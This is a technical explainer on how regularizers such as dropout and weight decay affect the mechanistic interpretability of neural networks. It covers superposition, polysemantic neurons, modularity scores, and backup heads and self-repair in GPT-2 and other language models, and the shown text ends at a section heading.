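# How training choices make neural networks easier or harder to interpret

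## What makes a neural network easy or hard to read?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose an architecture, training data and a score to improve, and a training procedure then adjusts the weights until the score is good. Anyone with the finished network can print every weight and intermediate result, but working out what those numbers compute is much harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that attempts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the difficulty to the fact that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

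Two networks that perform equally well can differ in legibility, which is how easily people or automated tools can examine a network's internal parts and work out what it computes. Part of the difference comes from training. Developers adopted dropout, weight decay and similar techniques mainly to make networks perform better on new data, but these techniques also influence where a network represents a piece of information. For example, one network may use a single neuron to represent whether text is inside quotation marks, while another may spread that information over hundreds of neurons that also do other jobs.

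### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The output is called the neuron's activation, and it can change from one input to the next even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

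Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it in two steps:

- stream after attention = stream before + attention output
- stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

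Attention moves information between tokens. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one token at a time. It maps the residual stream onto a wider row of neurons, applies the activation function to each, and maps the result back. In a language model, "neurons" usually means the ones in these MLPs. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus everything earlier layers added. This lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts.

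A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "inside a quotation". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. The influential paper *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any of them. Researchers usually treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature as a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In a classic example from word encodings, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Barez and colleagues regard this picture of features as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

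If features are directions, they have no particular reason to line up with the axes of the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a network with identical behaviour. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so the same rotation would change the computation. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which makes it possible for features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it.

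### Localized and distributed representations

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example from neuroscience to show that neurons can encode the same things in very different ways. Suppose a network has to represent four shapes, each in four colours. It could use sixteen neurons, one for each combination. It could use eight, one per colour and one per shape, so that a green square activates two of them. Or it could use four, by numbering the sixteen combinations in binary. The four-neuron code uses the fewest neurons but is by far the hardest to read, because no neuron in it means anything alone. A later neuron that takes a weighted sum of the four also cannot, in general, pick out everything green.

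People have called both the eight-neuron and the four-neuron codes "distributed", which Olah thinks confuses two opposed strategies. The eight-neuron code builds objects out of reusable features, so someone who learns what the eight neurons mean can read all sixteen objects. A more useful distinction is where each feature is stored. A representation is localized if it holds a feature in one or a few identifiable neurons or weights, and distributed if it holds the feature jointly across many neurons that each also help represent other features. The eight-neuron code is therefore localized, even though it uses two neurons for every object.

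### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, and a monosemantic neuron responds to one. For example, vision models contain neurons that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* objects to using the two terms interchangeably, as many people do, because polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is a proposed explanation for it.

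Rotating features' directions can make neurons polysemantic without creating superposition. If one feature lies along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), each of the two neurons carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons become polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, and no information is lost, because rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore define superposition by the directions alone in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Under their definition, the features' directions must overlap, and some procedure must still recover each feature to within a chosen error.

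Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. A four-neuron network can learn to multiply two numbers, x and y, by approximating the squares of x + y and x − y and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons would respond to both x and y when tested on each separately, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the inputs don't need to share neurons. The essay on polysemanticity gives this example but no clear demonstration of the same effect in a real model, and it suggests that superposition probably causes a substantial share of polysemanticity.

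How to read a network depends on why its neurons are polysemantic. If the features are only rotated relative to the neurons, another rotation can align them. If there are more features than neurons, a condition called superposition, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, and a reader needs a tool that can recover overlapping directions. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but they can also be polysemantic without it, and researchers still dispute how much superposition occurs in the neurons of real language models.

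### Why rarely active features can share space

Two features can share one neuron and both remain usable. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features are each independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). A single hidden neuron, whose value may be negative, stores the first feature minus the second. The next layer treats the first feature as on if the value is positive and the second as on if it is negative.

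| Features that are on | Probability | Neuron's value | Features read back | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | Neither | 0 |
| First only | p(1 − p) | 1 | First only | 0 |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | Second only | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | Neither | 2 |

Only the last row produces an error, so the expected error is 2p². Giving the neuron to the first feature and always reporting the second as off has an expected error of p, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, sharing gives an expected error of 0.0002, and dedicating the neuron gives 0.01, fifty times as much. A fairer comparison would guess the average for the missing feature, which lowers its squared error to p(1 − p) and moves the threshold from one half to one third. The advantage of sharing depends on a nonlinear readout, because the best linear readout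 leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks they trained. Their toy model compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and is trained to rebuild the list with a ReLU. They controlled how often each feature was active and how heavily mistakes on it counted. With five features and two dimensions, when features were usually active, the model represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model always represented exactly as many features as it had dimensions. When the hidden layer also had an activation function, so that individual neurons mattered, monosemantic neurons gave way to polysemantic ones as features became rarer, and some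 networks had both.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the sharing of dimensions among features as an allocation problem. Each feature receives between zero and one dimension, and the total cannot exceed the number of dimensions available. In the paper's toy model, the best allocation gives each of the most important features a full dimension, makes moderately important features share, and ignores the least important. Making a network easier to read by ending this sharing therefore means dropping features or widening the network. These results may not apply to large networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from their work.

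### Penalties, noise and the rotation test

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. A regularizer is a penalty, noise source or constraint that steers training toward some solutions over others. Penalties enter as a second term:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

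The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. When λ is zero, training optimizes only for the task, and as λ grows, training accepts worse task performance in return for a lower penalty. Four regularizers matter most for legibility.

| Regularizer | Acts on | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Activations | At each training step, set each activation to zero with probability q and divide the survivors by 1 − q; stop doing so after training |
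| Weight decay | Weights | At each step of size η, multiply every weight by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the normal update |
| L1 penalty | Weights or activations | Add λ × (abs(v₁) + abs(v₂) + …) to the loss |
| L0 constraint | Weights or activations | Allow at most k nonzero values |

An L2 penalty adds λ times half the sum of squared weights to the loss. Weight decay is equivalent to it under plain gradient descent, but not under optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the update for each weight. Both pull less on a weight as it shrinks, so small weights persist. An L1 penalty pulls with constant strength however small a value gets, so small values end up at exactly zero.

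An L0 constraint, which limits the number of nonzero values, is the most direct way to get zeros but the most awkward to train with. Barez and colleagues explain that the count provides no useful gradient, because slightly changing a nonzero value leaves the count unchanged. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead enforce the limit after each update by keeping the largest entries in every weight matrix and setting the others to zero. They tighten the limit gradually during training, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

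The 45-degree rotation shows that an L1 penalty favors directions aligned with individual neurons, while an L2 penalty does not. The L2 norm of a direction is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, which is 1 for the aligned direction and 1.41 for the rotated one, so an L1 penalty is 41% larger for the rotated direction. The difference grows as a direction spreads over more neurons. With entries of 0.1 on each of a hundred neurons, the L2 norm is still 1, but the L1 norm is 10.

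An L1 penalty encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Weight decay alone does not, though it may affect legibility in less direct ways. A network is easier to read if each neuron also represents only one feature, but an L1 penalty does not ensure this. Two rarely active features incur the same penalty whether they share a neuron or sit on separate ones, and random starting weights can put them together by chance.

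### How researchers measure legibility

Legibility has no agreed unit. Experiments use stand-ins, and a training method can look good on one and poor on another.

Gao and colleagues measure how interpretable a network is by counting the connections in its circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string, they look for the smallest circuit that still performs the task. They ablate everything outside the circuit by freezing each removed part at its average activation, then count the remaining connections. They call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. A small circuit may consist of parts that nobody can interpret, and it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't closely match what the full network computes. In a replication, *weight sparse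 circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, some parts did one job in the extracted circuit and a different one in the full network.

Another approach is to count the neurons that can be described accurately. A language model writes a short explanation of each neuron, which is scored by how well it predicts the neuron's activity on new text. GPT-4's explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 captured more than half the variance for 5,203 of them, under 2%. A low share may mean that the network is messy, but it may equally mean that the explaining model is weak or that the concepts have no short name in English. Even a high share would not prove much about the network's computation, since, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

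Modularity is the degree to which a network's parts divide into groups with strong connections inside them and weak connections to each other. A typical score compares the share of connection strength that falls within groups with the share expected from random wiring. Because the score measures only wiring, a well-separated group can still consist mostly of polysemantic neurons, and a strong connection may carry little signal on real inputs.

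The effective number of features is meant to measure superposition directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. They compute each dictionary entry's share p of the total activation, then the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ p log p, and report e raised to the power H. The result is 8 when eight entries have equal shares and close to 1 when one entry dominates. They then divide it by the number of neurons, and a ratio above 1 indicates superposition. On 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, the measure correlated at 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights.

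The count can't be checked this way in real networks. It depends on the autoencoder, and when Bereska and colleagues set the sparsity penalty too low, the count kept rising as they enlarged the dictionary. They recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings and advise against reading it as a literal count. A lower ratio also doesn't necessarily mean that a network is easier to read, since a network that has learned less will score lower.

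Toy models allow a more direct score because the experimenter knows the true features. For each feature, Elhage and colleagues divide the squared length of its direction by the total overlap of all features with that direction, which gives the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a version that skips one normalization. A feature that the network has practically discarded, with a length of about a millionth, scores 1 in that version but near 0 in the original.

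Finally, researchers can test whether they understand a network well enough to change it. Model editing aims to alter one fact or behaviour in a trained model without affecting the rest, so a fair test checks both the intended change and any side effects. Successful editing is closer to what a developer would want than any count of neurons, but it is only weakly related to how easy the network is to read. Barez and colleagues note that even correctly identifying a mechanism may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate for the one being edited.

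### Words with several senses

In a language model, a neuron that fires for "bank" in both "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank of the river" looks polysemantic by the standard measures, but it may just be detecting the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this happens, using 407 words with several senses and nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured how much neuron activity overlapped between sentences that share a word but not a meaning, and between sentences that share a meaning but not a word. Sharing the word produced more overlap in every model. In the largest, Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for sentences sharing a word and 0.076 for sentences sharing a meaning.

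Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words failed to distinguish the words' senses. Quadrupling the dictionary size barely changed that proportion, so a simple shortage of space seems unlikely to explain it. One feature was automatically labeled as representing adjectives and adverbs that intensify descriptions of sound, but it fired on 47.5% of all inputs and responded to 232 of the ambiguous words regardless of sense.

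Among pairs of inputs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, about 57% shared a word form, but the dataset was made up of ambiguous words, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary text. After Ait Hou and Hwa's correction, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers, no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, but it still leaves about nine in ten flagged neurons classified as before. When they restricted ROME, an editing method that rewrites a single association by changing MLP weights, to neurons that distinguish senses, its selectivity score rose slightly, from 0.519 to 0.540.

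The effect is better established than its source. Ait Hou and Hwa express the excess overlap from shared words as a fraction of the full range of overlap, and in GPT-2 this fraction falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. For the raw token encodings, before any layer has acted on them, it is between 0.71 and 0.88 across the models. They argue that the MLPs do more than pass this signal along, but the numbers also fit a simpler explanation, in which the input already contains word identity and the layers gradually work out the meaning. In either case, absolute counts of polysemantic neurons in language models are probably somewhat too high. Comparisons between training methods should be less affected, provided that both networks learn from the same text and the method does not change how early a network separates the senses of a word.

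## Does dropout spread information across neurons?

Developers use dropout to stop a network from depending too heavily on any one neuron. At each training step, it turns off a random selection of neurons, so a network that keeps important information in a single place will sometimes lose it. This favours spare copies of a feature spread over many neurons, which can make the network harder to interpret. But dropout also works against the tight packing of features that superposition depends on, which can make the network easier to interpret.

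### Why dropout favours spare copies

Take a unit that simply adds up its inputs. One input, x, arrives through a weight w, and training scores the output by its squared error. Let p be the probability that dropout removes the input (the q of the earlier table). The input then contributes 0 with probability p, and wx/(1 − p) the rest of the time. Its average contribution is still wx, but any single step misses that average:

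- with probability p, the squared miss is w²x²
- with probability 1 − p, the squared miss is w²x² × p²/(1 − p)²

Multiplying each miss by its probability and adding the two gives:

expected extra error = p/(1 − p) × w²x²

If dropout removes several inputs independently, their extra errors add up, so the expected loss with dropout is the ordinary loss plus this penalty for each input. This result is exact for a linear unit with squared error, but only a rough approximation for units with activation functions.

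If k neurons all carry the same x and the unit reads each with weight w/k, the total contribution is still wx. The penalty now contains k terms of (w/k)²x², which add up to w²x²/k, so splitting one weight equally across k copies divides the penalty by k. With p = 0.1 and wx = 1, the expected extra error is 0.111 for one neuron and 0.056 for two copies. The unit loses the whole signal in 10% of steps when it reads one neuron, but in only 1% when it reads two copies, with about half the signal lost in another 18%.

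Shrinking the weight and enlarging the activation to match doesn't reduce the penalty, because the penalty depends only on their product. But copying a feature leaves fewer neurons for other features, since ten neurons that all carry one feature could have carried ten different ones.

### Why dropout also discourages tight packing

A feature that spans n neurons is undisturbed in a training step only if dropout removes none of them, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a dropout rate of p = 0.1, that is 90% for one neuron, 35% for ten and about 0.5% for fifty. Spreading a feature across more neurons therefore makes disturbances more frequent but smaller. Losing one neuron only weakens the signal if the neurons are copies of each other, but if they also carry other features, those can be disrupted too.

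In the 45-degree rotation from the previous section, one feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (−0.71, 0.71). When only the first is on, the readout for the second adds −0.5 and 0.5 and correctly gets zero. If dropout removes one of the neurons, the two numbers no longer cancel, and the second feature appears partly on. At p = 0.1, the expected extra error is 0.056 for each feature, or 0.111 in total, the same as for a feature that sits on one neuron. At least with a linear readout, mixing two features over two neurons doesn't reduce the error, whereas keeping two real copies of a feature halves it.

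Superposition relies on small overlaps staying small, so one would expect dropout to reduce it. Small experiments that add dropout to the hidden layer of Elhage and colleagues' toy model mostly support this. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the model never arranged five rare features in a pentagon. At most, it represented two pairs of features pointing in opposite directions, and these pairs lined up with the neurons. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results.

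The dropout models also performed worse, but that doesn't seem to fully explain why they had less superposition. A model without dropout still had much more superposition when training stopped at the same level of performance. The one exception was when features were usually active and differed in importance. Dropout then slightly increased the overlap because it led the model to represent the less important features weakly.

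Dropout can also give a layer a preferred basis where it had none. The toy model's hidden layer has no activation function, so rotating it changes nothing, and without dropout the features' directions point at every angle equally often. Dropout breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. In runs with two hidden neurons and rare features, low dropout rates produced directions that pointed away from the axes, so each feature was spread over both neurons. Above a rate of roughly 50%, the directions lined up with the axes instead. The effect weakened or disappeared when features were frequently active.

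Dropout can therefore spread features across neurons at one rate and localize them at another. It is unclear why. Language models normally use rates well below 50%, so the localizing effect may have little practical importance for them.

### Fewer features, but not necessarily clearer neurons

Bereska and colleagues used their measure, the effective number of features, to look for the same reduction in networks that solve a task. The networks had 16 to 128 hidden neurons and learned three parity problems at once. In each problem, the network had to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. As the dropout rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to half. The drop was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

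They propose that redundant copies use up space, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network drops the less essential ones. They contrast this with earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner, who found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic by forcing features into redundant codes. Both findings can hold at once, because a layer can represent fewer features overall while each neuron takes part in more of them. That layer would be no easier to interpret neuron by neuron, even though its superposition score had improved.

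Accuracy fell along with the feature count, so the count may have dropped partly because the networks had learned less. But Bereska and colleagues also found that the count can fall as a network improves. They studied grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly begins to generalize after much further training. When a network trained to add numbers modulo 53 began to generalize, its feature count dropped sharply, apparently because it replaced a memorized table with a compact rule. Bereska and colleagues describe both the dropout and the grokking results as preliminary.

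They also studied adversarial training, in which developers train a network on inputs that they have altered slightly to cause mistakes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs. If so, adversarial training should reduce superposition, but the effect turned out to depend on how much spare capacity the network had:

- On tasks with two classes, the feature count rose to as much as double. On tasks with ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
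- Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, early layers lost up to half their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many.

This pattern had exceptions, but it resembles the dropout result, in which wide networks changed less than narrow ones. It also complicates the common observation that adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret. If their feature count sometimes goes up, having fewer features can't be the whole explanation.

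### Four failed predictions about modularity

If dropout favours copies, researchers should find them when they look for groups of similar neurons. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 270 networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They trained nine networks at each of 30 regularization settings: nine strengths of L2 penalty, seven strengths of L1 penalty on the weights, and fourteen dropout rates from 0.05 to 0.7. The L1 and dropout runs also had mild weight decay. The researchers discarded the 21 networks that scored below 80% on test images, all very heavily regularized, and analysed the other 249.

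They defined a module as a group of neurons that behave alike, and measured the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer in eight ways. Four of the measures are "upstream" and concern how neurons respond to inputs, for example whether two neurons' activations vary together from image to image. The other four are "downstream" and concern how neurons affect the output or the loss. For each measure, an algorithm searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

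Q = share of similarity inside groups − share expected by chance

The chance term depends on how similar each neuron is to all the others combined. Lange and colleagues wrote down four predictions before running the experiment, and all four proved at least partly wrong.

| Prediction | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout lowers modularity | It spreads each function over many neurons | Dropout raised it more than either penalty did |
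| An L2 penalty has little effect | The L2 norm is unchanged by rotation | The L2 penalty raised it |
| An L1 penalty on weights raises it | Groups keep fewer connections to each other | The effect was surprisingly weak and resembled that of L2 |
| All eight measures broadly agree | They all describe what neurons do | Upstream and downstream measures grouped the neurons differently |

The L1 and L2 results may look alike because the two penalties left a similar share of weights close to zero. The L2 result also shows that the rotation test is not enough to determine what a penalty does inside a trained network with ReLUs.

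The dropout result was the largest surprise. The effect was strongest for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The number of groups changed only slightly and was usually between two and six, so the higher score had to come from a sharper contrast between neurons in the same group and neurons in different ones. Lange and colleagues concluded that dropout had pushed the neurons within each group toward being near-copies of each other. They inferred this from the scores and did not test what happens when a copy is missing, but we would expect near-copies from the penalty derived above.

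### The same pattern in the weights

Researchers had already seen dropout raise a different kind of modularity, one that depends only on how strongly neurons connect. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each network as a graph of neurons, with the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link. They used an algorithm to divide the graph into 12 groups, then calculated the fraction of each group's connection strength that leads outside the group. The sum of these fractions, called the n-cut, is 0 if the groups are completely separate and 12 if every link leads outside its group, so a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

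They then shuffled the weights within each layer and measured again to see how much of the score comes merely from having some large weights and many small ones. Most of the clearest results came from networks they had pruned by removing weights late in training until 90% were gone.

| Network and data | Pruned? | N-cut without dropout | N-cut with dropout | Dropout network after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
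| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | Yes | 8.88 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Yes | 8.69 | 8.11 | 9.13 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Yes | 10.46 | 10.27 | 10.07 |
| VGG, a larger convolutional network, CIFAR-10 (photographs) | No | 8.19 | 8.84 | 8.28 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Yes | 8.13 | 6.34 | 7.98 |

Dropout made the multilayer perceptrons more clusterable, both in absolute terms and relative to their shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which this work replaced, notes that one might expect the opposite because dropout should encourage a neuron to draw on many earlier neurons instead of a few. Lange and colleagues suggest that near-copies may explain the increase in clusterability as well as their own result.

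The effect is less general than the perceptron results suggest. The small convolutional networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, and dropout made the VGG less clusterable before pruning but more clusterable after it. The effect was also small on MNIST. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, and dropout lowered that share only from 74% to 70%, so the groups were still far from separate. L1 and L2 penalties had irregular effects. After pruning, perceptrons trained on MNIST with an L1 penalty were far less clusterable than their shuffled versions, with an n-cut of 10.06 compared with 2.72.

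### Why a higher score does not mean a more legible network

Copied neurons raise Q. Suppose a layer has four neurons, where the first two are copies of each other, the last two are copies of each other, and the pairs have nothing in common. All of the similarity is within the pairs, compared with half expected by chance, so Q is 0.5. If all four neurons were equally similar to each other, Q would be 0. The layer of copies scores well even though it holds only two different signals, and its neurons may still be polysemantic.

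Upstream and downstream measures also disagree. When Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by their effect on the output, neurons that respond to the same inputs did not reliably belong together. We therefore can't assume that a group found with one kind of measure does one job. Lange and colleagues also say that the rise in their score under dropout has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

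Showing that groups of neurons have distinct functions takes more evidence than a clustering score. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) measured how much a network's performance depends on a group (importance) and how consistently the group's neurons respond to features of the input (coherence). They found important and coherent groups, including some identified from the weights alone, so clusters can be a useful place to start looking for groups with distinct functions.

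Near-copies make a network easier to interpret in one way, since anyone who works out what one of them does has worked out the rest. But they can make ablation results misleading. If ten neurons carry equal shares of a signal, removing one takes away only a tenth of it, so the neuron looks unimportant. Researchers have found a more complicated version of this problem in language models.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

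Each attention layer in a transformer contains several attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit of these heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When the researchers disabled all three, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%.

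Other heads had taken over. The researchers picked out the eight with the largest direct influence after the removal and called them backup name movers. Four of them had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. Two copied both names equally, and the other two did something else. The researchers hypothesized that dropout had caused this by training the model to cope with missing parts, but they said more work was needed to find the real origin.

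Later measurements confirm that the backups matter. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing the three name movers lowered the score gap from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the backups' direct contribution roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. The gap fell by a further 0.57 when they held the backup heads at their normal outputs to stop them responding to the removal. Such heads can look irrelevant when judged only by their effect in the intact model, so the method ranks heads by how much more they matter once the main heads are gone.

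The dropout hypothesis is plausible, since dropout penalizes relying on a single source. But part of the apparent repair after the name movers are removed comes from reduced suppression, rather than from spare copies that were already running. *Copy Suppression* (2023) gives evidence from GPT-2 small's weights that the name movers' output keeps the backup heads from attending to the correct name, so removing the name movers lets the backup heads attend to it. Another set of heads normally lowers the score of a name that earlier heads have copied, and these heads lower it less when there is less copying to counteract.

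### Self-repair without dropout

The main evidence against the dropout hypothesis comes from a language model trained without any dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this model, which has 7 billion parameters and belongs to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the model's preferred answer.

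In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution and made up for part of the loss. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the leading answer, reduced it less after the removal. Both changes resemble what happens in GPT-2.

Self-repair is common. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across several model families and sizes when they removed individual heads, using ordinary text instead of a narrow task. The repair was incomplete, varied a great deal between prompts, and sometimes overshot. One cause they identified is that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output, so if removing a head shrinks the stream, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. But rescaling isn't the main explanation for GPT-2's backup heads, because when Gong and colleagues held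 it fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Training without dropout won't make ablation trustworthy, so a researcher who removes one part of a model still has to check how the other parts respond.

Dropout may also prevent some interactions between layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. This makes a model harder to interpret, because a feature that appears in one layer's output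 may be gone a layer later. The pattern was missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues point out that both designs apply dropout after the attention and MLP steps.

The dropout penalty suggests a reason. It depends on the square of each contribution, so two contributions that cancel each other still incur it. A later layer could adjust to what remains of an earlier layer's output after dropout, but dropout would disturb that adjustment too. This is only a conjecture, since the seven families differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare models that differ only in dropout and look for both self-repair and cancellation. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared models trained with and without dropout, but tested performance and editing instead. Performance was better without dropout, and one of two editing methods worked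 slightly better without it.

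## Does weight decay make a network's computations simpler?

Weight decay keeps shrinking every weight, so a weight stays large only if training on the task keeps pushing it back up. This should remove the parts of a network that contribute little and leave a simpler computation. In small networks it does, sometimes dramatically. But weight decay does not directly favor one neuron over several copies of it. The evidence from language models is also indirect.

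### How an L2 penalty can remove neurons

An L2 penalty rarely brings a single weight to exactly zero, but weights in a network act in pairs. A ReLU neuron with one input weight, a, one output weight, b, and no bias turns an input x into b × ReLU(ax). Doubling a doubles the neuron's activation, and halving b cancels that change, so the output stays the same, but the L2 penalty, (a² + b²)/2, usually changes.

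| a | b | Product ab | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

All three neurons compute the same thing. Moving from a = 4, b = 1 to a = b = 2 cuts the cost from 8.5 to 4, and no further rescaling can reduce it, because

(a² + b²)/2 = |ab| + (|a| − |b|)²/2

The last term is zero when the two weights are equally large, which leaves |ab|. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under idealized gradient descent with weight decay, the difference between the squared input and output weights shrinks exponentially whatever the data, so the weights approach this balance during training.

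Once each neuron's two weights, a and b, are equal in magnitude, the L2 penalty on a whole layer equals λ times the sum of |ab| over its neurons. This is an L1 penalty on each neuron's strength, the product of its two weights. A neuron's weights shrink to zero unless an extra unit of strength would lower the task loss by at least λ.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) proves that the same argument works for a neuron with many inputs, with the length of the input weight vector replacing |a|. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) extends it to neurons with several outputs and to deep networks. The argument requires an activation function that scales the way ReLU does. GPT-2's smoother activation function doesn't quite scale this way, so the result is only approximate for GPT-2's neurons.

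### Why duplicates cost nothing extra

Splitting the neuron with a = b = 2 can give two identical neurons, each with input and output weights of √2 (about 1.41). Each has strength 2 and a penalty of 2, so together they produce the same output as before with the same total penalty of 4. With k copies, each has a penalty of |ab|/k, so the total is still |ab|. Weight decay therefore penalises one neuron and many copies of it equally, whereas dropout favours the copies.

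The surplus neurons don't have to be identical. In a network with one input, each ReLU neuron adds a kink to the output curve, and the neuron's strength is the change in slope there. A curve whose slope only increases, from 0 to 4, has a total slope change of 4 whether it has one kink or a hundred. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that the networks with the lowest total strength always include one with the fewest possible neurons, but can also include networks with arbitrarily many.

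They study a penalty that does discourage splitting. It raises each neuron's strength to a power p below 1 before adding the results. With p = ½, one neuron of strength 4 has a penalty of 2, while two of strength 2 have a total penalty of 2.83. For one-input networks that fit N data points exactly, they prove that minimizing this penalty never requires more than N − 2 neurons, and that a small enough p gives the fewest neurons possible. But gradient descent may not reach the minimum. Ordinary training with weight decay has this problem too, and according to *PathProx* (2022), it seldom finds the sparse solutions that exist in theory.

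Xu and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLU neurons, starting from large random weights, on four data points from a curve with two kinks. The network fitted the points within about 450 passes through the data, while its neurons still pointed in many different directions. Weight decay then shrank the neurons until their strengths levelled off after around 16,000 passes. By 80,000 passes, the remaining neurons had gathered into two tight groups, and the network's output closely matched the true curve.

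Neurons that share a direction respond in proportion to each other, so each group acts as a single neuron. The computation became about as simple as the curve, but many neurons still carried it out. Someone who noticed this duplication would have only two things to understand in the network. They would still face the same problem with ablation that dropout's near-copies create.

### A network that memorizes first

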